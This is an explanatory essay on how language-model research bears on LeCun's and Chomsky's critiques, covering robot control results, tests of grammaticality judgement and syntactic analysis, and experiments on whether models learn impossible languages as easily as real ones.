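In the language-model approach to robotics, researchers take a vision-language model, a network trained on text and images, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented such a system, π0.5. It controlled a wheeled robot with two arms that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, putting dishes in the sink and wiping up spills. The model first writes the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movement. When the researchers left web data out of its training, it got worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, so knowledge from web text and images had evidently helped it to act.

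Loading a dishwasher has become a standard robot demonstration. The robot maker Figure released videos of a humanoid robot doing it in September 2025 and January 2026. A company's video shows that the robot did the task once, but not how often it drops a glass or how it would do in someone else's kitchen.

Measured results are less encouraging. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, robots had to complete 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry, built on π0.5, earned 26% of the available score, including credit for partly completed tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that robots struggle in unstructured environments, while autonomous vehicles have reached mass deployment. LeCun's complaint about household robots is therefore still largely accurate, but it is weaker as an argument against language models in particular, because no other approach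 has solved the problem either.

V-JEPA 2 shows how far his own had got by June 2025. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, with LeCun among them, trained it on more than a million hours of video from the internet. They then trained a predictor P on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it could estimate the next state of the scene from the current state s and an action a. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program imagines many possible actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to that picture:

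$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\lVert P(s,a)-s_{\text{goal}}\rVert$$

After each action, V-JEPA 2 looks again and makes a new plan. On robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a controller trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts or fewer. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to choose each action, and a person had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages for these tasks.

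These are respectable results from very little robot data. They support LeCun's view that a machine can learn useful physics by watching, but not the contrast with children. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about sixty times the waking life of a four-year-old, and could still barely distinguish possible events from impossible ones on IntPhys 2.

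## What did Chomsky predict that language models would get wrong?

Chomsky argued against statistical models of language in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), 66 years before he wrote about ChatGPT. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed that nobody had ever used either string, or even any part of one, and concluded that any statistical model would reject both as equally remote from English.

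This is true of a model that only counts. If it has never seen "green" followed by "ideas", it gives that pair a probability of zero, so the whole sentence gets zero too, and so does the reversal. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried a slightly cleverer model, which sorts words into 16 classes that it works out from newspaper text. The probability that the word v follows the word w is then

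$$P(v\mid w)=\sum_{c=1}^{16}P(c\mid w)\,P(v\mid c)$$

where c is a class. Such a model need never have seen "green ideas". If "green" tends to come before nouns, and "ideas" tends to appear where other nouns do, the pair gets a reasonable probability, while "ideas green" gets a much lower one. Pereira's model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

Chomsky wrongly assumed that a statistical model has no basis for judging a new combination of words. Pereira's model used only the previous word to predict the next, so it was far too simple to be a grammar of English, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about "any" statistical model.

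Chomsky also held that being grammatical is different from being probable, and Pereira's result does not refute that. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". It is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, and it is almost certainly more common than a grammatical sentence about a cabinet key too rusted to fit the keyhole.

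### The claims in the 2023 essay

By March 2023, language models wrote fluent, mostly grammatical English. In their New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull criticized the models on other grounds, making four main complaints besides the claim about impossible languages.

| Subject | Claim | Support in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Models may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | An analogy with "John ate", but no trial on a model |
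| Explanation | Models describe and predict, but don't explain | The example of a falling apple |
| Moral judgement | Models can't balance creativity with ethical constraint | Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a conversation with ChatGPT |
| Human language | Models "differ profoundly" from people in how they reason and use language | Children learn a grammar from very little data |

The essay describes a child's "operating system" as completely different from that of a machine learning program. If that is right, studying the program is a poor way to learn about the child. This comes close to claiming that we can learn nothing about human language from language models, though the essay never says so outright.

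Chomsky and colleagues use a falling apple to show what they mean by an explanation. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. They call explaining in this way thinking, and say that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

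ChatGPT could write that the apple fell because of gravity, since many textbooks say so. The claim must therefore be about how a model arrives at its answers. Vafa and colleagues' experiment with planetary orbits gives it some support, because their network predicted the planets' positions accurately without learning anything like Newton's law. But one network trained only on orbits can't show that no network would do better. Chomsky and colleagues also call prediction without explanation "pseudoscience" even when the prediction is correct, so correct predictions alone can't refute them.

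The moral claim rests on weaker evidence. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars to make it habitable for people. ChatGPT listed considerations on both sides and said that, as an AI, it had no perspective of its own. The essay treats this answer as moral indifference caused by a lack of intelligence, and concludes that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". Yet the essay also says that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI, replied in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT noncommittal, through reinforcement learning, because it is a consumer product. If a company trains a model to avoid taking sides, the model's evasive answers are not evidence that it couldn't take a side.

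### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

That leaves the claim about interpretation, which anyone with access to ChatGPT could have checked in a minute. It depends on a peculiarity of English:

| Sentence | Who would be talking? |
|---|---|
| John is too stubborn to talk. | John |
| John is too stubborn to talk to Bill. | John, to Bill |
| John is too stubborn to talk to. | Other people, to John |

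Removing "Bill" changes who does the talking. "To" then has no object, and English speakers take the missing object to be John. John can't also be the talker, because English would then require "to talk to himself". So the talkers must be people in general.

Chomsky and colleagues expect a model to get this wrong because of a misleading analogy. Removing "an apple" from "John ate an apple" leaves "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. A program that extended this pattern would interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to someone or other.

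Chomsky and colleagues expect this mistake because, they say, the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But few English speakers could explain the rule either, and they understand the sentence easily. The essay also says that children develop their grammar unconsciously. So being unable to explain a rule does not lead to misreading sentences that follow it. Chomsky and colleagues may instead mean that a model contains nothing that functions as a grammar. That would make mistakes more likely, but they need to show that it is true.

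They also say only that a model "may well" misread the sentence, so a correct reading doesn't contradict them. In the previous sentence, they say without hedging that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". But they don't say how to recognise a superficial prediction, so this claim is too vague to test.

On the day the essay appeared, a user of the forum MetaFilter checked this by asking ChatGPT what the sentence means and posting its answer in the discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT said that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that it is difficult or impossible to communicate with him. This is substantially correct, and ChatGPT can't have learned it from an essay published that morning.

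Aaronson also tried the sentence on ChatGPT, and thought it bizarre that Chomsky had not. He tested whether ChatGPT could tell from the context if the words were a whole sentence or a fragment of a longer one, so his success does not show whether the prediction about who is talking to whom was right.

One correct answer on a forum is weak evidence that ChatGPT understood the grammar, because the sentence was already well known and the word "stubborn" suggests a person who is hard to reason with. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of later models on the two readings. A good test would use new sentences in which common sense favours the wrong reading. "Anna is too shy to talk to" means that other people can't talk to Anna, though we would expect a shy person to avoid talking. Researchers could pair it with "Anna is too shy to talk", ask models who would be doing the talking in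 each, and put the same questions to people, some of whom would probably make mistakes too.

### Asking a model what is grammatical

Researchers have tested a broader version of the worry much more thoroughly. If models lack a grammar, they should have trouble telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) showed two versions of GPT-3 and the early ChatGPT 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They asked ten times about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The sentences covered eight phenomena, including adjective order and centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. One ungrammatical example, slightly shortened, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later", which lacks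 a verb for the athlete, such as "won" after "hired".

The models were right only 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They had a strong tendency to answer yes. The GPT-3 version davinci3 answered yes 89% of the time, and its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers also changed when the question was repeated. Eighty native speakers were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition.

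Dentella and colleagues concluded that there was no good reason to adopt language models at that stage of development as theories of human language. This is more cautious than Chomsky's claim that the models have defects nobody can remove. They ran their tests between November 2022 and February 2023, before GPT-4 came out.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied that this method tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. They paired each sentence with a new one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. By this measure, the same two versions of GPT-3 had perfect or near-perfect scores on every construction except centre embedding. People had also done badly on centre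 embedding, with 47% of their judgements correct.

People also disagreed about some other sentences. Dentella and colleagues had classed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their participants accepted such sentences. The larger the difference in probability between a sentence and its partner, the more people's judgements tended to favour the more probable one.

Hu and colleagues then gave newer models the same instructions that the human participants had received. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the official answers more often than people did. The sentences were already online by then, so the models may have done better because they had seen them in training. It is also unclear whether outscoring people shows human-like judgement. According to Goldberg, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o can match either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the question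 is asked.

Some questions sound bad because they ask about a part of the sentence that the speaker has treated as background. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings showed a similar link between what a sentence puts in the background and which versions of it sound acceptable.

### Why no cut-off works

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had held models to an easier standard, since people can judge a sentence without seeing another to compare it with. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, grammatical sentences should have probabilities above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones should not. The best possible cut-off classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 58% for the other, hardly better than the yes-or-no answers.

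Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, showed why we should expect this even from a model that knows the grammar perfectly well. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing, as well as on whether they said it correctly:

$$\log P(\text{sentence})\approx\log P(\text{message})-\text{cost of errors}$$

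Suppose one message has a probability of one in a million, another has a probability of one in a trillion, and a grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable.

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The grammatical version is more probable in both rows. But no probability cut-off separates the two columns, because the ungrammatical version of the common message is a thousand times more probable than the grammatical version of the rare one. GPT-2 likewise gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, and the results fitted it.

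This answers the argument from cut-offs, but part of Chomsky's objection remains. If a model's only measure of grammar were the probability of a sentence, it could not recognise, as people do, that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is odd but well formed. The linguist Roni Katzir has written that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the networks for a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then fitted a simple formula to separate the originals from the copies using the network's internal numbers, much as Gurnee and Tegmark had done for latitude. When they applied the formula to sentences linguists had collected to test grammar, it generally separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical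 ones better than probability did.

The formula was worse than probability at telling sensible sentences from silly ones when both were grammatical, as we would hope if it detects grammar rather than plausibility. It also worked to some extent in languages the researchers had not used to fit it. For one of Google's Gemma models, a randomly chosen good Swedish sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. In Chinese the figures were 67% and 58%.

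These scores are well short of perfect, and they don't show that the model uses this information when it writes. The three papers on this side of the dispute also aren't independent, since Roger Levy of MIT is an author of all of them. But Katzir's "entirely foreign" now looks too strong. The networks learned only to predict text, yet they came to represent something close to the difference between ungrammatical and merely unlikely sentences.

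### Can models explain the rules?

Chomsky and colleagues' premise that models "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" fairly described ChatGPT in 2023. *Can Chat GPT solve a Linguistics Exam?* (2023) reports that, on the exam, ChatGPT classed "give a doughnut" as an object and claimed that a group of words is a phrase if it can be a subject or an object. The proper test is whether a single word can replace the group.

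Some linguists were more impressed by GPT-4. In *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion*, Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023) described it as the first model able to analyse language as well as use it. A larger test changed that assessment. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised February 2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked four models to diagram the structure of new sentences. Three linguistics graduate students marked each diagram right or wrong, and the majority decided.

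| Diagrams marked correct (30 sentences per task) | o1-preview | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind | 87% | about 36% |
| Words moved from their original position | 93% | 27% |

The other models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1. One ambiguous sentence, "Eliza wanted her cast out", could mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. All four models said that the sentence was ambiguous, but only o1-preview drew correct diagrams of both structures. The diagrams are better evidence than the yes-or-no answers, because every sentence in that task was ambiguous and a model that always said yes would have identified them all correctly.

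In the task on nested phrases, o1-preview also had to add another layer. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", it produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". The new sentence is nearly unreadable but grammatical, and the prose is now the work of a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired. Such sentences almost never occur in ordinary text, so the model can't have relied on seeing many of them.

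The task on moved words is the closest any of these studies comes to testing Chomsky's example, "John is too stubborn to talk to". It included sentences like "John is easy to please", where the reader has to understand "John" as the missing object of "please". GPT-4 got only 6 of the task's 30 diagrams right, while o1-preview got 28.

As a claim about what such models can never do, the premise lasted less than two years. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Beguš and colleagues suspect that it did better because of its chain of thought, though they did not test the model without it.

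Chomsky means more by explanation than drawing a diagram. The model applied a theory that linguists had already published, and it didn't have to discover why English has these rules. Beguš and colleagues say it is not yet known whether models can analyse their own grammar or propose new theories. But most linguistics students aren't asked to do that either, and the essay's premise was only that models can't explain the rules.

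A correct diagram might also have nothing to do with how the model processes the sentence. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this problem with an experiment that doesn't mention grammar. People and models saw an example of a sentence with some words deleted, and then had to delete words from a new sentence. In the paper's illustration, "John found the cat", 53% of the deletions remove "the cat", 44% remove "found the cat" and only 3% remove "John found". A structure that groups "found" with "the cat" accounts for 97% of these choices, while one that groups "John" with "found" accounts for 56%. The structures the researchers reconstructed this way were generally similar in depth and width to the ones linguists draw.

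### Does a correct answer count?

Chomsky's defenders can reply that none of this matters, because producing correct output is not the same as knowing a language. One of them commented on Aaronson's post that ChatGPT can't interpret sentences, and that its output only seems to come from something that has interpreted them. Aaronson answered that in that case language models only seem to write working code and do students' homework.

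The serious version of the reply uses Chomsky's own distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, what the speaker does with it. Linguists need the distinction because people make mistakes that don't reflect their knowledge. Many readers don't notice the missing verb in the sentence about the trophy, for example, and linguists attribute this to limited memory rather than ignorance of English. A model might do the opposite and perform well without competence.

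A list of memorised answers could perform well on a fixed set of questions without any knowledge of grammar. But the list would not help with new sentences, which many of the tests above used. Anyone who denies that the model has competence therefore has to say that it handles new sentences by some other means. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) warns against ruling out competence by definition, arguing that a system may have a genuine ability that works quite differently from ours.

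The reply is also expensive, because it makes wrong answers worthless as evidence too. Bayes' rule shows why. After a correct answer, the odds that a model has a grammar are

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{grammar})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no grammar})}$$

If correct answers are no evidence at all that a model has a grammar, a model without one must be right just as often as a model with one. It must also be wrong just as often, so wrong answers aren't evidence either. Someone who holds this view can't cite a misreading of "John is too stubborn to talk to", or the errors that Dentella and colleagues found, as evidence that models lack a grammar. Dentella and colleagues are more consistent, arguing that people who count fluent output in favour of models must also count strange errors against them.

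Correct answers on many sentences can together be strong evidence that a model has a grammar, though a defender could reasonably say that a correct answer on a single famous sentence is weak evidence. If a model without a grammar would get each of 20 unrelated new sentences right 80% of the time, and a model with one would do so 99% of the time, then 20 correct answers in a row multiply the odds that the model has a grammar by about 70.

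A defender of Chomsky could instead claim only that models work differently from human minds, without predicting how they behave. That may well be true, and researchers can look for evidence of it inside the networks or in how they learn. But Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the differences "place significant limitations on what these programs can do", and a claim that could be true even if models answered every question correctly cannot support that conclusion.

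## Do language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones?

The easiest criticism to test in the 2023 essay by Chomsky and colleagues is that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They write that people, by contrast, have a universal grammar that limits the languages they can learn. An impossible language here is one that no child could acquire in the normal way.

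The complaint that language models can learn impossible languages is about what linguists can learn from the models, since this ability wouldn't make a model any worse at English. Some very simple rules appear in no known language, and Chomsky explains their absence by saying that the human mind can't acquire them naturally. A learner that could acquire every rule equally easily wouldn't explain why those rules are missing. The essay also attributes the supposed superficiality of the models' predictions to this lack of limits, but that does not follow, because a program could learn two languages with equal ease and still learn both thoroughly.

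Chomsky and his allies have stated the claim even more strongly. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues quote Chomsky as saying that this property of the models "can't be modified". They also quote Johan Bolhuis and colleagues as saying that models produce impossible languages just as well as natural ones, if not better. When Kallini and colleagues trained small models on both kinds of language, the models had more difficulty learning the impossible ones. Later experiments have given conflicting results about how general this is.

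### What makes a language impossible?

Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, but the usual candidates have rules that count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, uses an old example of Chomsky's to contrast such rules with those of real languages. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", so a learner might guess that English forms questions by moving the third word to the front. But that rule turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" The real rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, however many words come before it. It depends on how the words group into phrases, which linguists call hierarchical structure. According to Hunter, rules of this kind are found throughout human languages, while no known human language has a pattern that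 only a counting rule can describe.

Even if none of the world's languages use a rule, that does not prove that children couldn't learn it. The rule might be missing because it makes communication harder, or through historical accident. Raising a child on an invented language that uses the rule would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

In the best-known experiment on people, published in 2003, Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues scanned the brains of German-speaking adults as they learned a few rules of grammar. Some were real rules of Italian or Japanese, and others were invented but used the same vocabulary, such as one that put the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language, increased as the volunteers learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones.

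This suggests that the adult brain handles the two kinds of rule differently. It doesn't show that the invented rules are impossible to learn, because the volunteers learned them. The volunteers were also adults who already had a language, and they learned only a handful of rules. Hunter thinks that people can pick up a simple counting rule in a laboratory with mental faculties other than language. If he is right, we can infer little from a volunteer's success about what a child would acquire. By the same reasoning, a model that learns one counting rule might still learn structural rules more easily.

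### Scrambled English

The experimental support for the essay's claim came from a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. As Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* explains, they trained copies of one network on English and on three distorted versions of it. In one version, they reversed the order of the words after a random point in each sentence. They then tested each copy on the grammar of its own language, and the copies trained on distorted English were nearly as accurate as the one trained on real English. But they used a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind ChatGPT.

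Kallini and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million English words that approximates what a child hears. To create each impossible language, a program altered every sentence by a fixed procedure. They trained five models per language, each on ten to twelve passes through the text. All the languages came from essentially the same English sentences, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results.

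Their main measure was perplexity, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Kallini and colleagues published their results as graphs, but *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical results for GPT-2 on the same kinds of language, from separate runs on about 10 million words of BabyLM. The table shows how each language changes the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". R is a marker at a random position, and S marks a singular verb. Each impossible language has a control, which is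 ordinary English with any markers added in natural or harmless places.

| Language | Example | Perplexity compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | +84% |
| Fixed shuffle (one order for each sentence length) | He messy . lf his very books cleans he | +58% |
| Even and odd tokens separated | He his messy he . cleans very books lf | +30% |
| Reversed after the marker | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he | +10% |
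| Fully reversed | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He | +1% |
| Verb marker four tokens late | He clean his very messy books S he lf . | +8% |
| Verb marker four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . | +33% |

Kallini and colleagues found a similar order among the shuffled languages. Clear differences appeared after about 500 of the 3,000 training steps, and unaltered English had the lowest perplexity of that group throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control. The researchers describe the differences among the counting languages as "quite minimal", which doesn't fit well with the 33% in the table, so the size of the differences depends on the details of training.

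### Counting to four

Perplexity is a coarse measure of how well a model learns the counting languages, because each sentence is ordinary English except for the position of one marker.

In the control language, "He cleans it with a big red broom" becomes "He clean S it with a big red broom", with the marker directly after the verb. Under the four-word rule, it becomes "He clean it with a big S red broom". To predict the marker under this rule, a model has to identify the verb, track that its subject is singular, count four words ("it", "with", "a" and "big"), and then predict S between two adjectives. If the subject is "They", it has to predict P in the same place. If one of the four words is "bookshelf", which is split into three tokens, the model must also count those tokens as one word.

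Kallini and colleagues therefore measured each model's surprisal at the marker itself. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token, so a marker with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has ten bits. The control model had the lowest surprisal for markers in the right place. When the researchers left a marker out, it also had the highest surprisal for the word that came instead. The model that had to count tokens did better than the one that had to count words, as we might expect, since the models read text as tokens.

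They also tested how the models tracked singular and plural. They copied internal activations from a run with a plural subject into a run with a singular one, and checked whether the model now gave P a higher probability than S. All three models stored this information in much the same way, but the control model learned to do so earlier, after about 1,500 steps. The counting rules were thus harder for GPT-2 to learn than the control, but it did learn them to some extent.

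Hunter objects that this comparison tests the wrong thing. In the control language the marker is next to its verb, while in the counting language it is four words away. GPT-2 may just learn markers more easily when they are close to their verbs. Linguists observe that when related words are apart, phrase structure determines the distance between them, never a count of words.

He proposes a fairer comparison, in which both markers can be some way from the verb:

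| Marker four words after the verb | Marker after the verb's object |
|---|---|
| She paint the fence with care S | She paint the fence S with care |
| She paint it with a small S old brush | She paint it S with a small old brush |

If GPT-2 learned the structural language more easily, that would be evidence of a preference for structure over counting. Hunter does not predict the result in his paper, but Quanta Magazine reports that he suspects the networks will find the structural language harder to learn. Kallini's team told the magazine that they would take up his proposal in their next study.

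His objection is correct, but it doesn't save the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. Even if GPT-2 has more trouble learning a counting language because the marker is far from the verb, the difference in difficulty still counts against that claim.

### Less predictable or harder to learn?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or more random than English.

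The criticism of the random shuffle is correct. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so predicting a random order takes about 22 bits (log₂ 3,600,000), however good the learner is. Predicting the order of ten words in English takes far fewer bits, because few of those orders make sentences. A high perplexity on randomly shuffled text is therefore no evidence of which languages a model learns more easily.

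A fixed shuffle, by contrast, turns each English sentence into exactly one shuffled sentence, and anyone who knows the recipe can undo it. The shuffled sentence therefore has the same probability as the original, and by the chain rule an ideal predictor would have the same average perplexity on both. Richard Futrell, one of Kallini's co-authors, made this point to Quanta Magazine. The higher perplexity on fixed shuffles must come from the learner, though a defender of Chomsky can reasonably reply that such an arbitrary recipe would be hard for any learner, with or without a universal grammar.

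Kallini and colleagues think the models prefer languages with information locality, in which words that help predict each other are usually close together. Shuffling separates these words. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, by McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), tests this preference with artificial languages of six symbols. The researchers generated several strings with short-range patterns and interleaved them, so the symbols in between didn't help predict the next one. In the hardest language, a model had to look back past eight useless symbols. The control language placed the same strings end to end.

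GPT-2 ended within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but it learned the woven languages more slowly, and the delay generally grew with the distance it had to look back. It therefore learned the woven languages with "equal facility" if that means eventually learning them equally well, but not if it means learning them as quickly.

DeBERTa, a model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right, learned the woven languages as easily as the controls. GPT-2's preference for local patterns may therefore come from autoregressive prediction, although the two models differ in other ways. People also hear a sentence one word at a time. If taking in words in order is why both people and GPT-2 prefer local patterns, universal grammar may not be needed to explain why some kinds of language don't exist.

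### Beyond English

Kallini and colleagues altered only English. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also tested Italian, Russian and Hebrew, and added an impossible language made by swapping the first and third tokens of every sentence. Reversing part of each sentence made English, Italian and Russian harder to learn, as Kallini's result would suggest. But all four languages were slightly easier for the model to learn after the swap, and Italian was easier when every sentence was completely reversed.

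In a later, larger test, three of the same researchers trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each (Ziv, Lan and Chemla 2025, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*). The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, almost exactly what chance would give. In many cases, the learning curves for the real and altered languages nearly coincided.

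This is the best evidence for equal facility in transformers, though the total combines very different alterations:

| Alteration | Real language easier |
|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 languages |
| Reversing the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping the first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
| The other three alterations together | 16 of 27 |

Swapping the first and third tokens leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so we would expect a small difference at most. Full reversal keeps words that belong together close to each other. Kallini and colleagues concede that a fully reversed language may look syntactically plausible, although reversal disrupts things like how pronouns refer back to nouns. Counting wins also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

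These points don't explain why the fixed shuffle of whole sentences mattered so much less here than in Kallini's experiments. Ziv and colleagues suggest that their technical choices may be responsible, such as using whole words as tokens and not raising the learning rate gradually at the start. They add that a good measure of how natural a language is shouldn't depend on such details, which is a fair criticism of the whole method.

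They also compared different languages with one another, but this evidence is weaker. In the four-language study, real English was harder than fully reversed Italian, Russian or Hebrew. In the nine-language study, Italian and Russian were harder than every version of every other language, including English. The ranking of whole languages changed so much between two studies by overlapping teams that it is a poor guide to which languages are possible.

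Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, reduced this problem by using texts with the same content in 12 languages. According to McInnerney and colleagues' summary, the models could largely distinguish real languages from impossible versions of the same languages, but some real languages were harder for the models than impossible versions of others. The models' perplexity also did not separate word orders found in human languages from those that are not.

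Some languages are unlikely but not impossible. Languages like English, which put the verb before its object, usually put words such as "in" before the noun, while languages like Japanese, which put the verb last, usually put the equivalent words after the noun. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Tianyang Xu and colleagues trained models on text that broke tendencies of this kind. According to McInnerney and colleagues, the models took longer to learn the altered languages but reached similar perplexity, so the comparison again depends on whether one measures speed or final performance. Children learn real languages that break these tendencies, so the result is little evidence about impossible languages.

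### Newer and larger models

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2 with the LSTM, an older recurrent design. One impossible language reversed every English sentence, and another made negation depend on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 did clearly worse on the impossible languages, with a final loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.83 for English, 1.63 for the odd-even rule and 1.81 for reversed English. The LSTM's results fitted Chomsky's claim, as did Mitchell and Bowers's 2020 results with recurrent networks.

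The difference for reversed English is puzzlingly large. It corresponds to a perplexity about 2.7 times as high, whereas other researchers found almost no difference. The English text in Wang and Ma's experiment must also have been unusually predictable, because a loss of 0.83 means a perplexity of only 2.3, while the GPT-2 runs of Jia and colleagues had perplexities above 20 on English.

Bolhuis and colleagues claimed that models produce impossible languages just as well as real ones, but perplexity does not directly measure production. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) tested the claim in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, using models like GPT-2 trained on altered English. The models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences declined only gradually as the languages became less local. When generating text, however, they produced far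 fewer good long sentences, which contradicts the claim.

Janarthan and colleagues suggest that human languages of this kind might be missing because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition explain the absence differently. In their view, as Hunter puts it, no child would develop such a language in the first place.

Most of these experiments used models of about GPT-2's size, thousands of times smaller than the leading commercial ones. Jia and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and concluded that size makes impossible languages learnable, much as Chomsky said. When the marker came four words late, perplexity was higher than the control by 33% for GPT-2, 13% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and only 1.2% for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

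But a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had a gap of 1.9%, and one with half a billion had a gap of 2.2%, so most of the improvement came from switching model families rather than from size. These models had also been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before training on any impossible language. They only had to learn how the altered text related to English, much as an English speaker learns Pig Latin, so this is a poor test of which language a new learner would find easier. Even with that advantage, the largest model's perplexity was 17% higher on the fixed shuffle than on English.

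### Different from human limits

The general claim that language models learn impossible languages and real ones with "equal facility" is false. A fixed shuffle of English contains the same information as English, yet GPT-2 learned it more slowly and less well than the original in all of Kallini's runs. Yang and colleagues found that the difference largely holds in other languages, though Ziv and colleagues' results show that it is less reliable than the first experiments suggested. Nobody in this debate has trained a large modern model from scratch on an impossible language.

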